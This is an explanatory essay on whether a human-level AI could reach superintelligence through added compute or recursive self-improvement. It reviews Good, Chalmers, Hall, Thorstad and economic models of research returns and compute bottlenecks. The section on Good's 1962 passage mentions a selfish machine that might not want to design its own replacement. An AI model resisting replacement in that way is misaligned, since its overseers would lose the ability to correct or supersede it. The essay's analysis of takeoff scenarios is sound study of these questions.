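# Could a human-level AI become superintelligent, and would its developers wait for it to improve itself?

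## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence about as able as a typical person at most cognitive tasks, such as reading a contract, planning a journey or finding the error in a spreadsheet. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at almost all cognitive tasks. Researchers and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how a machine might get from human level to superintelligence and how long it would take.

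A human-level AI that can do AI research might become superintelligent by designing a better version of itself, or a better successor, which might then do the same. This is called *bootstrapping*. Its developers could instead give it more computing power (*compute*) by running more chips for longer. That takes money, but nobody has to wait for a discovery.

The *instability argument* connects the two questions. If more compute makes an AI more capable, and greater capability is worth a lot of money, then developers will buy the compute as soon as they have a human-level system to use it on. Human level would then be an unstable stage that AI passes through quickly, whether or not it ever learns to improve its own design. Bootstrapping might still happen, but it would matter less.

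### Which human, and which superintelligence?

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. This is a modest standard, since the median person cannot design a chip or write the software that trains a language model. But it sets only a minimum. Current models already outperform people at many tasks, so the first system to reach the median on nearly everything will be far above it in many areas.

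If human level were defined by what a machine is worth, a microscope might count as superhuman, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a person. This objection comes from the notes of the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The definition of human-level AI sets no limit on cost, so a system that matches an office worker but costs a thousand times as much to run would qualify, though hardly anyone would use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Human-level AI could therefore exist years before it is cheaper than a person, and a developer who can barely afford to run one copy cannot scale it up.

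Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for superintelligence than the everyday sense of the word suggests. A system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must finish about ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because without some such limit they could build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem, and no machine could ever beat them. Against twenty thousand experts, for example, the system would have about one year to do better than 200,000 person-years of work.

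Genewein and colleagues grant that a system at expert level in every field, and no higher, would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, between their two definitions. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore give opposite answers about whether a human-level AI could become superintelligent, because they have different bars in mind. Under the expert-level bar, the AI would have to go from matching a typical person to matching a good chemist, a good lawyer and a good engineer all at once. Under the strict bar, it would have to go from matching one ordinary person to matching an entire research field.

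The strict bar is easier to meet than it looks in one respect, because it allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of running copies. A large enough organisation of AIs could therefore meet it without any one copy becoming cleverer. *Superintelligence 5*, a later set of notes from the same reading group, sets out Bostrom's terms. A *speed* superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A *collective* superintelligence is many smaller minds working together, and it does best on tasks that split into parts. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. More compute increases speed and the number of copies fairly directly, but whether it improves quality is much harder to settle.

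### What compute is, and how it adds up

Developers use compute for three purposes. They use *training compute* to make a model, adjusting billions of its internal numbers until it performs well. They use *experiment compute* to test research ideas, most of which fail, before using any in a full training run. They use *inference compute* to run the finished model. With more inference compute, a developer can run more copies, run each copy faster, or let each copy reason for longer before it answers, which is often called *test-time scaling*. Giving an AI more compute can therefore mean training a bigger successor, which takes months, or letting the existing model reason for longer, which can start the same day.

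AI progress depends on algorithms as well as chips. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of ability, so if the compute needed falls by half, efficiency doubles. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose a laboratory has 600 chips, and training a model to a fixed standard takes all of them for a month. Its researchers then find a method that needs only a third of the compute, so 200 chips are enough. The laboratory also doubles its stock to 1,200 chips. It can now train six such models in a month, or use all 1,200 chips to train a single model that would have taken 3,600 under the old method, provided that the new method works as well at the larger size. The threefold gain in efficiency and the twofold gain in hardware multiply to give a sixfold gain in effective compute.

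For the world as a whole, Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: about 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 to be conservative. They also cite an estimate of 6 for efficiency, which would raise the product to 22.5. This one input therefore makes the yearly rate uncertain by a factor of two, which compounds to a factor of about a thousand over ten years.

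None of this measures ability. Six times the effective compute does not make a model six times as intelligent, and it is unclear what that would mean. Genewein and colleagues leave open how effective compute translates into capability. If each equal step in capability takes a constant multiple of the compute that the last one took, exponential growth in compute yields only linear progress. If capability rises in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially too.

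### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about superintelligence often switch between three questions that can have different answers: whether the AI can improve itself, whether more compute makes it more capable, and whether developers would buy that compute immediately.

Suppose the AI can't do useful research, but more compute makes it more intelligent and its developers are eager to pay for it. Superintelligence then arrives without self-improvement. Now suppose the AI is an excellent researcher, but its design gains almost nothing from more compute. Self-improvement is then the only route to superintelligence, and the instability argument fails. Or suppose both routes are open, but the developers hold back because of a law, a lack of money or fear of the result. AI could then stay at human level for years even though no technical obstacle prevents it from advancing.

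The term "self-improvement" is also ambiguous. Plenty of software improves itself in a weak sense, such as a chess program that learns from its own games. In *recursive self-improvement*, each improvement makes the AI, or its successor, better at finding the next one. An AI that speeds up its developers' coding has contributed to its successor, but that alone does not show that the improvement is recursive. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the types of self-improving software and analyses the limits that computation may place on how far recursive self-improvement can go.

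Genewein and colleagues list four routes from human level to superintelligence: scaling up compute, models and data; a change in the basic method; large groups of cooperating AIs; and recursive improvement. They expect progress on several at once, with gains on one route boosting the others. In the example of the laboratory with 1,200 chips, if an AI found the method that tripled efficiency and the developers paid for the extra chips, the sixfold gain came from both and cannot be divided cleanly between them. The three questions still need separate answers because the evidence for each is different. Research output bears on the first, performance at different amounts of compute on the second, and how companies spend their money on the third.

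### Where the argument started

Both routes appear in a single passage of *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). The statistician I. J. Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought that one could probably build a machine with a baby's latent intelligence at many times the expense, and that a "further small percentage increase in cost" would reach "the baby Newton and better". Its makers would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Progress as far as Newton would therefore come from spending more, and progress after that from self-improvement. Good also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

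He guessed that all this would happen by 1978. He also saw that it might fail, because a brain above a certain size might have problems of organisation that it couldn't overcome, as overgrown companies do. He thought such a limit unlikely. The whole passage depends on his claim that Newton costs only slightly more than an ordinary baby, but he offered no measurement to support it.

The best-known version came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

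Good's 1965 argument starts with a machine that already surpasses every human at everything, including designing machines. Given that starting point, it is hard to deny that the machine could design a better one, though that each new machine would keep finding large improvements is a further assumption. The inference fails for a human-level machine, because the median person cannot design an AI, and neither can a machine that only equals the median person at each task. Good's argument therefore describes what might happen after superintelligence, in the individual sense, but does not by itself show how a human-level machine would get there. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued for that missing step.

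In an e-mail exchange headed "Re: seed AI", Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), who went on to write much of the early literature on the dangers of AI, claimed to have invented the term *seed AI*. He explained it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. When his correspondent asked how anyone would make a program "understand", Yudkowsky referred him to a design document. According to the encyclopedia entry *Seed AI* on LessWrong, a forum where these ideas developed, such a program would probably begin with minimal intelligence and rise to human level and beyond over many rounds of rewriting. Good's machine begins above every human, so neither it nor the seed AI begins at human level.

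A later paper, *Intelligence explosion microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), took a broader view. It identified the key issue as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", which covers more computing power and faster computers as well as better algorithms.

By then the field was moving toward deep learning, the method behind today's AI, which trains very large networks on very large amounts of data. The result is an opaque mass of numbers, with no tidy source code for the machine to read and rewrite. Soares and Bensinger argue in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022) that the important conclusion still stands, namely that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly leave humans far behind. Seed AI, they say, was Yudkowsky's top guess at a time when nothing in AI worked well. It seemed then that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, and that anyone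 who understood it could build something small and clean that would take over the job of improving itself. Instead, people found brute-force methods that worked without much understanding. Soares and Bensinger accept that humans might therefore stumble into very powerful AI before it does much self-improvement, which is a large concession to the compute route.

Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that became far better than people without being a general intelligence. This is weaker evidence than they claim, because it shows that a machine can surpass the human level in a narrow domain, while the dispute is about general ability. Genewein and colleagues cite the same program as an example of how repeated self-improvement tends to level off.

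The essay's history is also open to dispute. Soares and Bensinger say that people talked about recursive self-improvement around 2008 mainly to answer those who said AI could never exceed humans by much. A reader objected in a comment below the essay that the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, actually intended to build a seed AI, citing its website from about 2006 and Yudkowsky's remarks in a 2011 debate. The objection seems right. Soares admits that he was not around at the time, and the institute took the idea seriously in its early publications. For example, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) has a section on seed AI and the singularity.

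But the objection is to the institute's plan, and superintelligence could be possible even if that plan failed. A bigger difficulty is that the conclusion is about "sufficiently smart" AI, and the essay doesn't establish that a machine with the abilities of a typical person would be smart enough.

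## How could a machine no more able than a person improve on itself?

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues for the step that Good left out, from a machine that equals people to one that surpasses them. He distinguishes three levels. *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

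1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He adds "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest, that keeps intelligent systems, including people, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He therefore concludes that superintelligence will come unless a defeater prevents it.

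For the first premise, Chalmers points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The second premise is the one that matters for a machine at human level. He defends it with the idea of an *extendible method*, a way of making intelligent systems that is easy to improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because parents can't have cleverer children by getting better at conceiving them. Brain emulation, which simulates a brain neuron by neuron, isn't extendible either, because a more accurate simulation of an average brain is still average. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. If an extendible method produces the first AI, its makers can improve the method to get AI+.

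In this step, the developers improve the method as they did before, without the machine's help, so even a human-level AI that couldn't write code would soon have a more intelligent successor.

The conclusion that an extendible method will lead to AI+ also requires the method to keep working through the whole range of human intelligence, though Chalmers says that the conclusion follows immediately. An extendible method yields systems more intelligent than the first AI, but the first AI may be only average, and AI+ has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human alive. An improvement that takes a machine from the average to the top tenth of the population fits the definition of extendibility without producing AI+.

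*AI self-improvement is possible*, a post on an online forum, gives some support for that claim. Genes and anatomy changed much more between early mammals and early apes than between early apes and humans, yet the later changes raised intelligence more. Only a few further changes separate an average person from the most intelligent. If the human range is that narrow, a method that reaches the middle of it should soon reach the top. This is close to Good's guess that a Newton costs only slightly more than an ordinary baby. But the argument is about brains, and the distance may not be as short for a trained network.

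Chalmers supports the third premise by turning Good's reasoning into an induction. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount, δ. If every machine that exceeds its creator's intelligence by at least δ can build a successor that exceeds its own by at least δ, then enough generations lead to superintelligence. This requires what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

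As evidence for the thesis, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small difference in design ability meant that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. The comparison also confuses intelligence with skill at design, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but less able to design machines. It is also unclear whether the difference was small. These objections seem right, and they leave the thesis with very little direct support. Whether the gains hold steady or shrink is an empirical question, and economists have built formal models to study it.

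### One more researcher

Thousands of people worked for decades to build today's AI systems. None of them could have done it alone, so a machine that equals one of them couldn't either. Suppose the field employs 10,000 researchers and a developer adds one machine as good as any of them. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a year's work would finish 53 minutes sooner. This estimate is generous, because the typical person is not an AI researcher and would add nothing.

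People seem to confirm this *parity objection*, since they have always had human-level intelligence and nobody has used it to become superintelligent. *My Superintelligence Skepticism* observes that high-IQ adults typically get no smarter as they age.

*AI self-improvement is possible* replies that people do improve themselves, as children. Humans take longer to grow up than any other animal. According to the post, this is because a child's brain uses the abilities it already has to build more advanced ones, and an AI could go through the same development in anywhere from five minutes to a day. A reader offers a simpler explanation, that a baby with a much larger brain would kill its mother at birth, so much of the growth has to come later. Even if the post is right about children, they stop at the adult level, so their example would show that a mind can raise itself to human level but not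 that a machine already at that level could go further.

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) discusses an older version of the objection. For half a century, researchers had tried to write programs that would learn to improve themselves, and every one had stalled at a low level. The most promising, AM and Eurisko by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, seemed to work well at first but then ran out of discoveries. Many researchers concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and they called the opposite belief the *bootstrap fallacy*.

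Hall adds that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build even a chimp-level AI, no matter how long they work on it. Humans may be able to build a human-level AI, which could then build another, but it doesn't follow that either the humans or the AI could build anything better.

Even so, Hall concludes that unlimited improvement is possible, because science is an example of it. Individual scientists have limited memories, grow old and cling to their theories, but the scientific community has no obvious limit to what it can learn. He therefore thinks the parity objection holds for an individual mind but not for a community. The average mind may fall just short of what self-improvement requires. Hall puts the level of a research scientist at an IQ of about 140 and notes that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers. Developers would have to bring AIs up to that level and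 run a community of them before improvement could become self-sustaining, so he expects any takeoff to be slower than others had imagined.

Hall also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but he got the order wrong. Genewein and colleagues cite a recent case in which AI translated a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Such skill at programming weakens the parity objection, which assumes that the machine is average at everything. Chalmers shows that his argument needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, so the machine need not have general intelligence. A machine with average judgement and poor social skills might still be an excellent builder of AI. Chalmers admits that it is an open question whether its other abilities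 would improve along with its programming.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks ability depends even less on the individual mind. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he compares brains to cities and economies, where the overall design matters less than having many capable parts. He thinks that humans outdid other primates mainly by sharing culture, and that a few geniuses account for little of the progress in research. On this view, no single insight could make an AI vastly more capable, because its ability doesn't reside in any one place.

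A reader complains below the passage that the sources Hanson cites are weaker than his assertions, and Muehlhauser agrees. Hanson is also arguing only against a *local* explosion, in which one small team's AI overtakes the rest of the world within days or months. AI systems spread throughout the economy could still rise far above human level together. And if humans pulled ahead by sharing what they learned, machines that share more quickly might pull ahead of humans.

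In another comment there, Hall agrees that a sudden explosion is unlikely, but he describes a different feedback loop, which doesn't require an AI to design its successor. Once AI visibly works, it attracts money and talent, so results come faster and attract more money. Aviation grew this way after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris.

Thorstad's main objections would apply even to a community of excellent machine researchers. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. After adjusting for inflation, each billion dollars of drug companies' research led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent so much more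 on research.

Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Better AI may depend not only on ideas but also on power stations, mines and chip factories, which people can't suddenly build thousands of times faster.

However, Thorstad is arguing against sustained, accelerating growth that makes machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that falling productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Research may not have to go further than that to produce a system at expert level in every field, which Genewein and colleagues would arguably count as a kind of superintelligence.

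### What a digital mind can do that a brain can't

Arguments that a machine no more able than a person could still improve on itself depend on features of software. Developers can copy an AI, run it faster, let its copies share what they learn, and edit its design. The advantages of digital minds that Genewein and colleagues list all grow with more compute or better hardware, while brains don't scale in this way.

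Hall assumed that a given sum would buy a thousand times as much computing power after ten years. He estimated that a human-level program could then read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Genewein and colleagues give a slower rate for hardware, about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, which would give a 58-fold gain over ten years. Cheaper compute also doesn't automatically make one mind faster. The same money buys more chips, which can easily run more copies, but a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last is harder to spread across them.

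*AI self-improvement is possible* notes that a transistor can switch more than ten million times as fast as a synapse, the junction between two neurons, can pass on a signal. But a mind made of transistors does not think ten million times faster, because each word takes an enormous number of operations to produce. For example, a language model that produces ten *tokens* (words or parts of words) a second writes about seven words a second, roughly three times the speed of speech.

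Speed also can't give an AI an ability it lacks. Hall suggests that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself in an exponential takeoff. If that is right, speed does little for self-improvement until the AI is as able as a researcher, after which it helps a great deal.

A company that needs a thousand experts on a new subject has to train a thousand people, but a developer can let one AI study the subject for a month, save its memory and start a thousand copies from that point. Genewein and colleagues add that identical systems can exchange the adjustments that learning makes to their internal numbers, so that each gains from the others' experience. Today's models mostly work with those numbers frozen, though. What they learn on the job goes into notes, which other copies must use compute to read. Genewein and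 colleagues list continual learning as an ability that researchers are still trying to add. They also warn that studying a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make good ones.

An AI might also try to improve itself by editing its design. Genewein and colleagues say that perhaps the most distinctive feature of AI is that we know its complete description, but for a neural network this is true only in a limited sense. Its abilities lie in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. A file of all the weights is complete, but like a map of every connection in a brain, it doesn't explain what any part does. A network doesn't perceive its own weights, just as a person doesn't perceive their own neurons, so an AI would have to study the file as an outside engineer would. The file would also be very long. At one token per weight, a trillion weights would be a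 thirtieth as long as a training text of 30 trillion tokens. An AI that is only as able as a person therefore has no obvious head start in understanding itself.

But engineers have made progress without that understanding. They change a network's size, data or learning rule, train it again and keep whatever works. An AI could do the same, which is an advantage over a brain. A surgeon can't save a copy of a patient, double the number of neurons in one region, test the result for a week and then restore the original.

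*AI self-improvement is possible* lists several ways for one system to modify another, which had produced mixed results. Networks that set the learning rate of other networks had done no better than simple formulas, and networks that write another network's weights had been hard to get working. Training a small network to imitate a larger one had worked well. So the useful advantage an AI has over a brain in building a better successor is that it can easily try changes and undo them. A serious trial may still require months of training, which thinking faster doesn't shorten.

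### How many copies could a developer run?

A developer can get more than one researcher from a human-level AI, most directly by copying it. After training the AI, the developer still has the chips used for training and can run copies on them. A rough calculation gives the number of copies those chips could run.

Let N be the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. Running the network on one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so generating a token takes about 2N operations. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computer must also work out how to change each weight. Training on all D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so the compute that trained the model could generate about three times as many tokens as the training data contains, whatever the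 model's size.

Assume D is 30 trillion, training took 100 days, and each copy generates ten tokens a second. The same chips could generate 90 trillion tokens in another 100 days. One copy generates 86.4 million in that time, so the chips could run about a million copies at once. Chips often run a model less efficiently than they train one, because they spend more time moving numbers in and out of memory. If they are a tenth as efficient, they could run about 100,000 copies.

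The result also depends on how many tokens the AI needs to do a person's work. A model may reach human level only by reasoning at great length, trying several approaches and checking each one. The first human-level systems may well work this way.

| Assumption | Copies that could run for 100 days |
|---|---|
| Ten tokens a second match a person's pace, with no loss of efficiency | 1,040,000 |
| The same, with chips a tenth as efficient | 104,000 |
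| A tenth as efficient, and ten times as many tokens for the same work | 10,400 |
| A tenth as efficient, and a hundred times as many tokens | 1,040 |

The last row alone answers the simplest form of the objection. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, while a copy can work all 8,760. A thousand copies would supply nearly half as many working hours as the field of 10,000 researchers in the earlier example, and 100,000 copies would supply about 44 times as many. The comparison holds only if each copy can do a researcher's job.

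### Would a million copies be a superintelligence?

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that running more copies doesn't make any of them more intelligent, but they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would amount to superintelligence. For a comparison with 20,000 experts, their strict definition requires 200,000 person-years of work in about one year. Counting only hours worked, 100,000 copies would supply about 440,000 person-years in that time. If they needed ten times as many tokens for the same work, they would supply only about 45,000 and fall short.

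The test compares copies of a typical person with experts, so matching the experts' hours is easier than matching their ability. On Hall's figure of 1%, a random million people would include about 10,000 at the level of a scientist or engineer, while a million copies of one average mind would include none. Hall also repeats the common view that Newton and Einstein saw things that ordinary people could not have seen however long they took. If he is right, a million average copies could check every line of a huge program, because that job can be split into parts, but still never discover general relativity.

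Coordination takes away part of the gain. Suppose that each of 100,000 copies writes a 500-token report every day, for a total of 50 million tokens. A copy generates 864,000 tokens a day, and reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, so a copy that read every report would use 58 times its daily share of compute. The organisation could easily run one such coordinator, which would use the compute of 58 copies out of 100,000, but it doesn't have enough compute for every copy to read everything. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. The calculation supports them on the chief executive, but the other copies would still know little of what their colleagues were doing.

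Duplicated thinking could be a bigger problem, because copies that start with the same knowledge and habits may have the same ideas. If 100,000 copies think of only 1,000 different approaches to a problem, an average of 100 copies try each one, and 99% of the first attempts are repeats. A coordinator can prevent this by assigning the approaches, but it can't assign one that nobody has thought of. A vote among the copies also doesn't correct a mistake they all share. In Hall's case for the scientific community, individuals often have the wrong bias, and science succeeds because different people try different ones. A million copies of one mind lack that variety because they all have the same bias.

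Developers could create variety by giving copies different instructions or training some of them as specialists. They would pay to train each specialist only once and could then copy it as often as needed. According to Genewein and colleagues, though, today's groups of AI agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising, and it is an open question how much more intelligent a group of near-identical models can become than its members.

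The copies also compete with their own experiments for chips. In the example, 100,000 copies occupy all the hardware that trained them. But AI research needs experiments as well as thought, and the copies have to wait for the results. If the developer sets aside half of the chips for experiments, it can run only 50,000 copies to design them.

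## Would AI-run research on AI keep speeding up without more compute?

Suppose a developer hands its research over to AI and buys no more chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, and those researchers find still better algorithms. But, as Thorstad argued, each improvement tends to take more work than the one before. *Self-sustaining acceleration* is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. It happens only if the AI workforce grows faster than the amount of work each new improvement requires.

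Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four AIs then running need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling.

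If each doubling requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and any number of them takes less than eight months in total. The pace stays constant only if the number of papers exactly doubles each time, which offsets the whole gain in AIs.

### The return to research

Economists have a standard equation for this. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the amount of research labour, human or AI:

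growth rate of A = A^(−β) × L^λ

The equation omits a constant that only sets the unit of time. The exponent β measures how fast research gets harder. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts by 29% the growth rate that a given workforce can achieve. The exponent λ measures how well the work divides among researchers. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. At 0.6, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate work.

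If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the number of copies that the chips can run. L then grows in proportion to A, and A can take its place in the equation:

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises only if λ is larger than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is the *return to research*, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When efficiency doubles, the chips supply twice as much labour. If r is 1.2, keeping growth constant takes only 1.8 times as much, so growth speeds up. If r is 0.7, it takes 2.7 times as much, so growth slows.

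The table follows two cases through ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain in efficiency, and compares them with steady growth. Both cases have β = 0.5 and start with a doubling time of six months. The length of each doubling is calculated from the growth rate at its start.

| | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | Constant rate | λ = 0.35 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
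| Fifth doubling | 4.5 months | 6 months | 9.1 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 15.3 months |
| All ten | 45 months | 60 months | 100 months |

An r above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast rise. With r at 1.2, ten doublings of efficiency take nearly four years, only 15 months less than at a constant rate. In the equation, each doubling takes less time than the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after about seven and a half years. A fixed number of chips can't deliver infinite ability, so r would have to fall below 1 before then.

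The initial speed-up from automation can matter more than whether progress then accelerates. In the earlier example, 100,000 copies supplied 44 times as many working hours as a field of 10,000 researchers. If the copies did equally good work, the extra labour would make progress 9.7 times as fast at λ = 0.6 and 3.8 times as fast at λ = 0.35. The ten doublings would then take less than five months at λ = 0.6 and about 27 months at λ = 0.35, even though progress slows down over time in the latter case. Without the extra labour, they would take 45 months at λ = 0.6, where progress accelerates.

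Forethought expects automation to cut the doubling time from about six months to a month or two. In its example with r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, efficiency still rises about 30-fold within a year. Processes with the same r can slow down at very different rates, depending on λ. Each doubling in Forethought's example takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 11% in the table, because Forethought ignores duplicated effort and sets λ to 1.

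### How large is r?

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any research, by comparing how fast efficiency has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If both triple every year, r is 1. Forethought collects estimates for several kinds of software, most of them from the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
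| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought gives most weight to image recognition, where the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate in the last row is much weaker because it divides a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which are poor measures of how many people worked on those algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several estimates, including a later one for language models of 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21.

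Forethought's best guess from these figures is 1 to 4. It raises the estimates perhaps twofold for improvements made after the main training, and perhaps twofold again for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. Neither factor is measured. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had more compute every year throughout the historical period, so some discoveries attributed to them may have been possible only with the extra chips. The threshold is in the middle of this range, so these estimates don't settle whether research on fixed hardware would accelerate.

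### Can thinking replace experiments?

The *compute bottleneck* is the limit that scarce experiment compute puts on the speed of research, however many researchers there are. A formula called the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function shows how such a limit arises:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of progress, K is compute and L is research labour, and all three equal 1 at the start. The two halves give compute and labour equal weight. ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. They are interchangeable if ρ is 1, while progress requires both if ρ is below 0.

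If ρ = −0.2 and compute stays at 1, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero as labour grows without limit, leaving Y = (½)^(−5) = 32. Even an infinite number of perfect researchers would speed up progress at most 32-fold. With ρ = −0.4, the limit is (½)^(−2.5), or about 5.7-fold.

| Research labour | Speed at ρ = 0 | Speed at ρ = −0.2 | Speed at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
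| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 | 5.7 |

A ceiling on speed also stops the acceleration, because near the ceiling extra copies add almost nothing while research keeps getting harder. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) prove that if ρ is below 0, an explosion on fixed compute requires ideas to get easier to find as they accumulate. They consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

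The condition is stricter even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, because only labour's share of the weight feeds back into the loop. If labour and compute have equal weights, an r of 1.2 is effectively 0.6, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a firm responds to such a change by buying far more compute per researcher, the two are easy to substitute. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easy, and it is above 1 when ρ is above 0 and below 1 when ρ is below 0.

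Their first model, which counts raw compute, gives an elasticity of 2.58. Firms increased compute per researcher by about 2.6% for every 1% that wages rose relative to the price of compute, so labour could easily replace compute and there would be no hard bottleneck. Their second model counts the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest AI models. The cost of those experiments rose faster than researchers' wages because the AI models grew so quickly. This second model gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

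The two results support opposite conclusions, and the data aren't good enough to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each firm and year. The staff figures include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same in every year, so the second model has no variation in the data to show how firms traded experiments against researchers. They acknowledge that this could make its estimate badly wrong. The first model has better data, but its result changed more than it should have when they added the size of training runs.

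Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, argues that compute would limit the speed-up, but only late in the process. Estimates of ρ from the rest of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between 2-fold and 100-fold. Most come from industries in which the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two, so applying them to a millionfold increase in researchers extrapolates far beyond the observed range. The estimates also cover only increases in the number of workers, while an AI workforce could be faster and more capable as well as larger.

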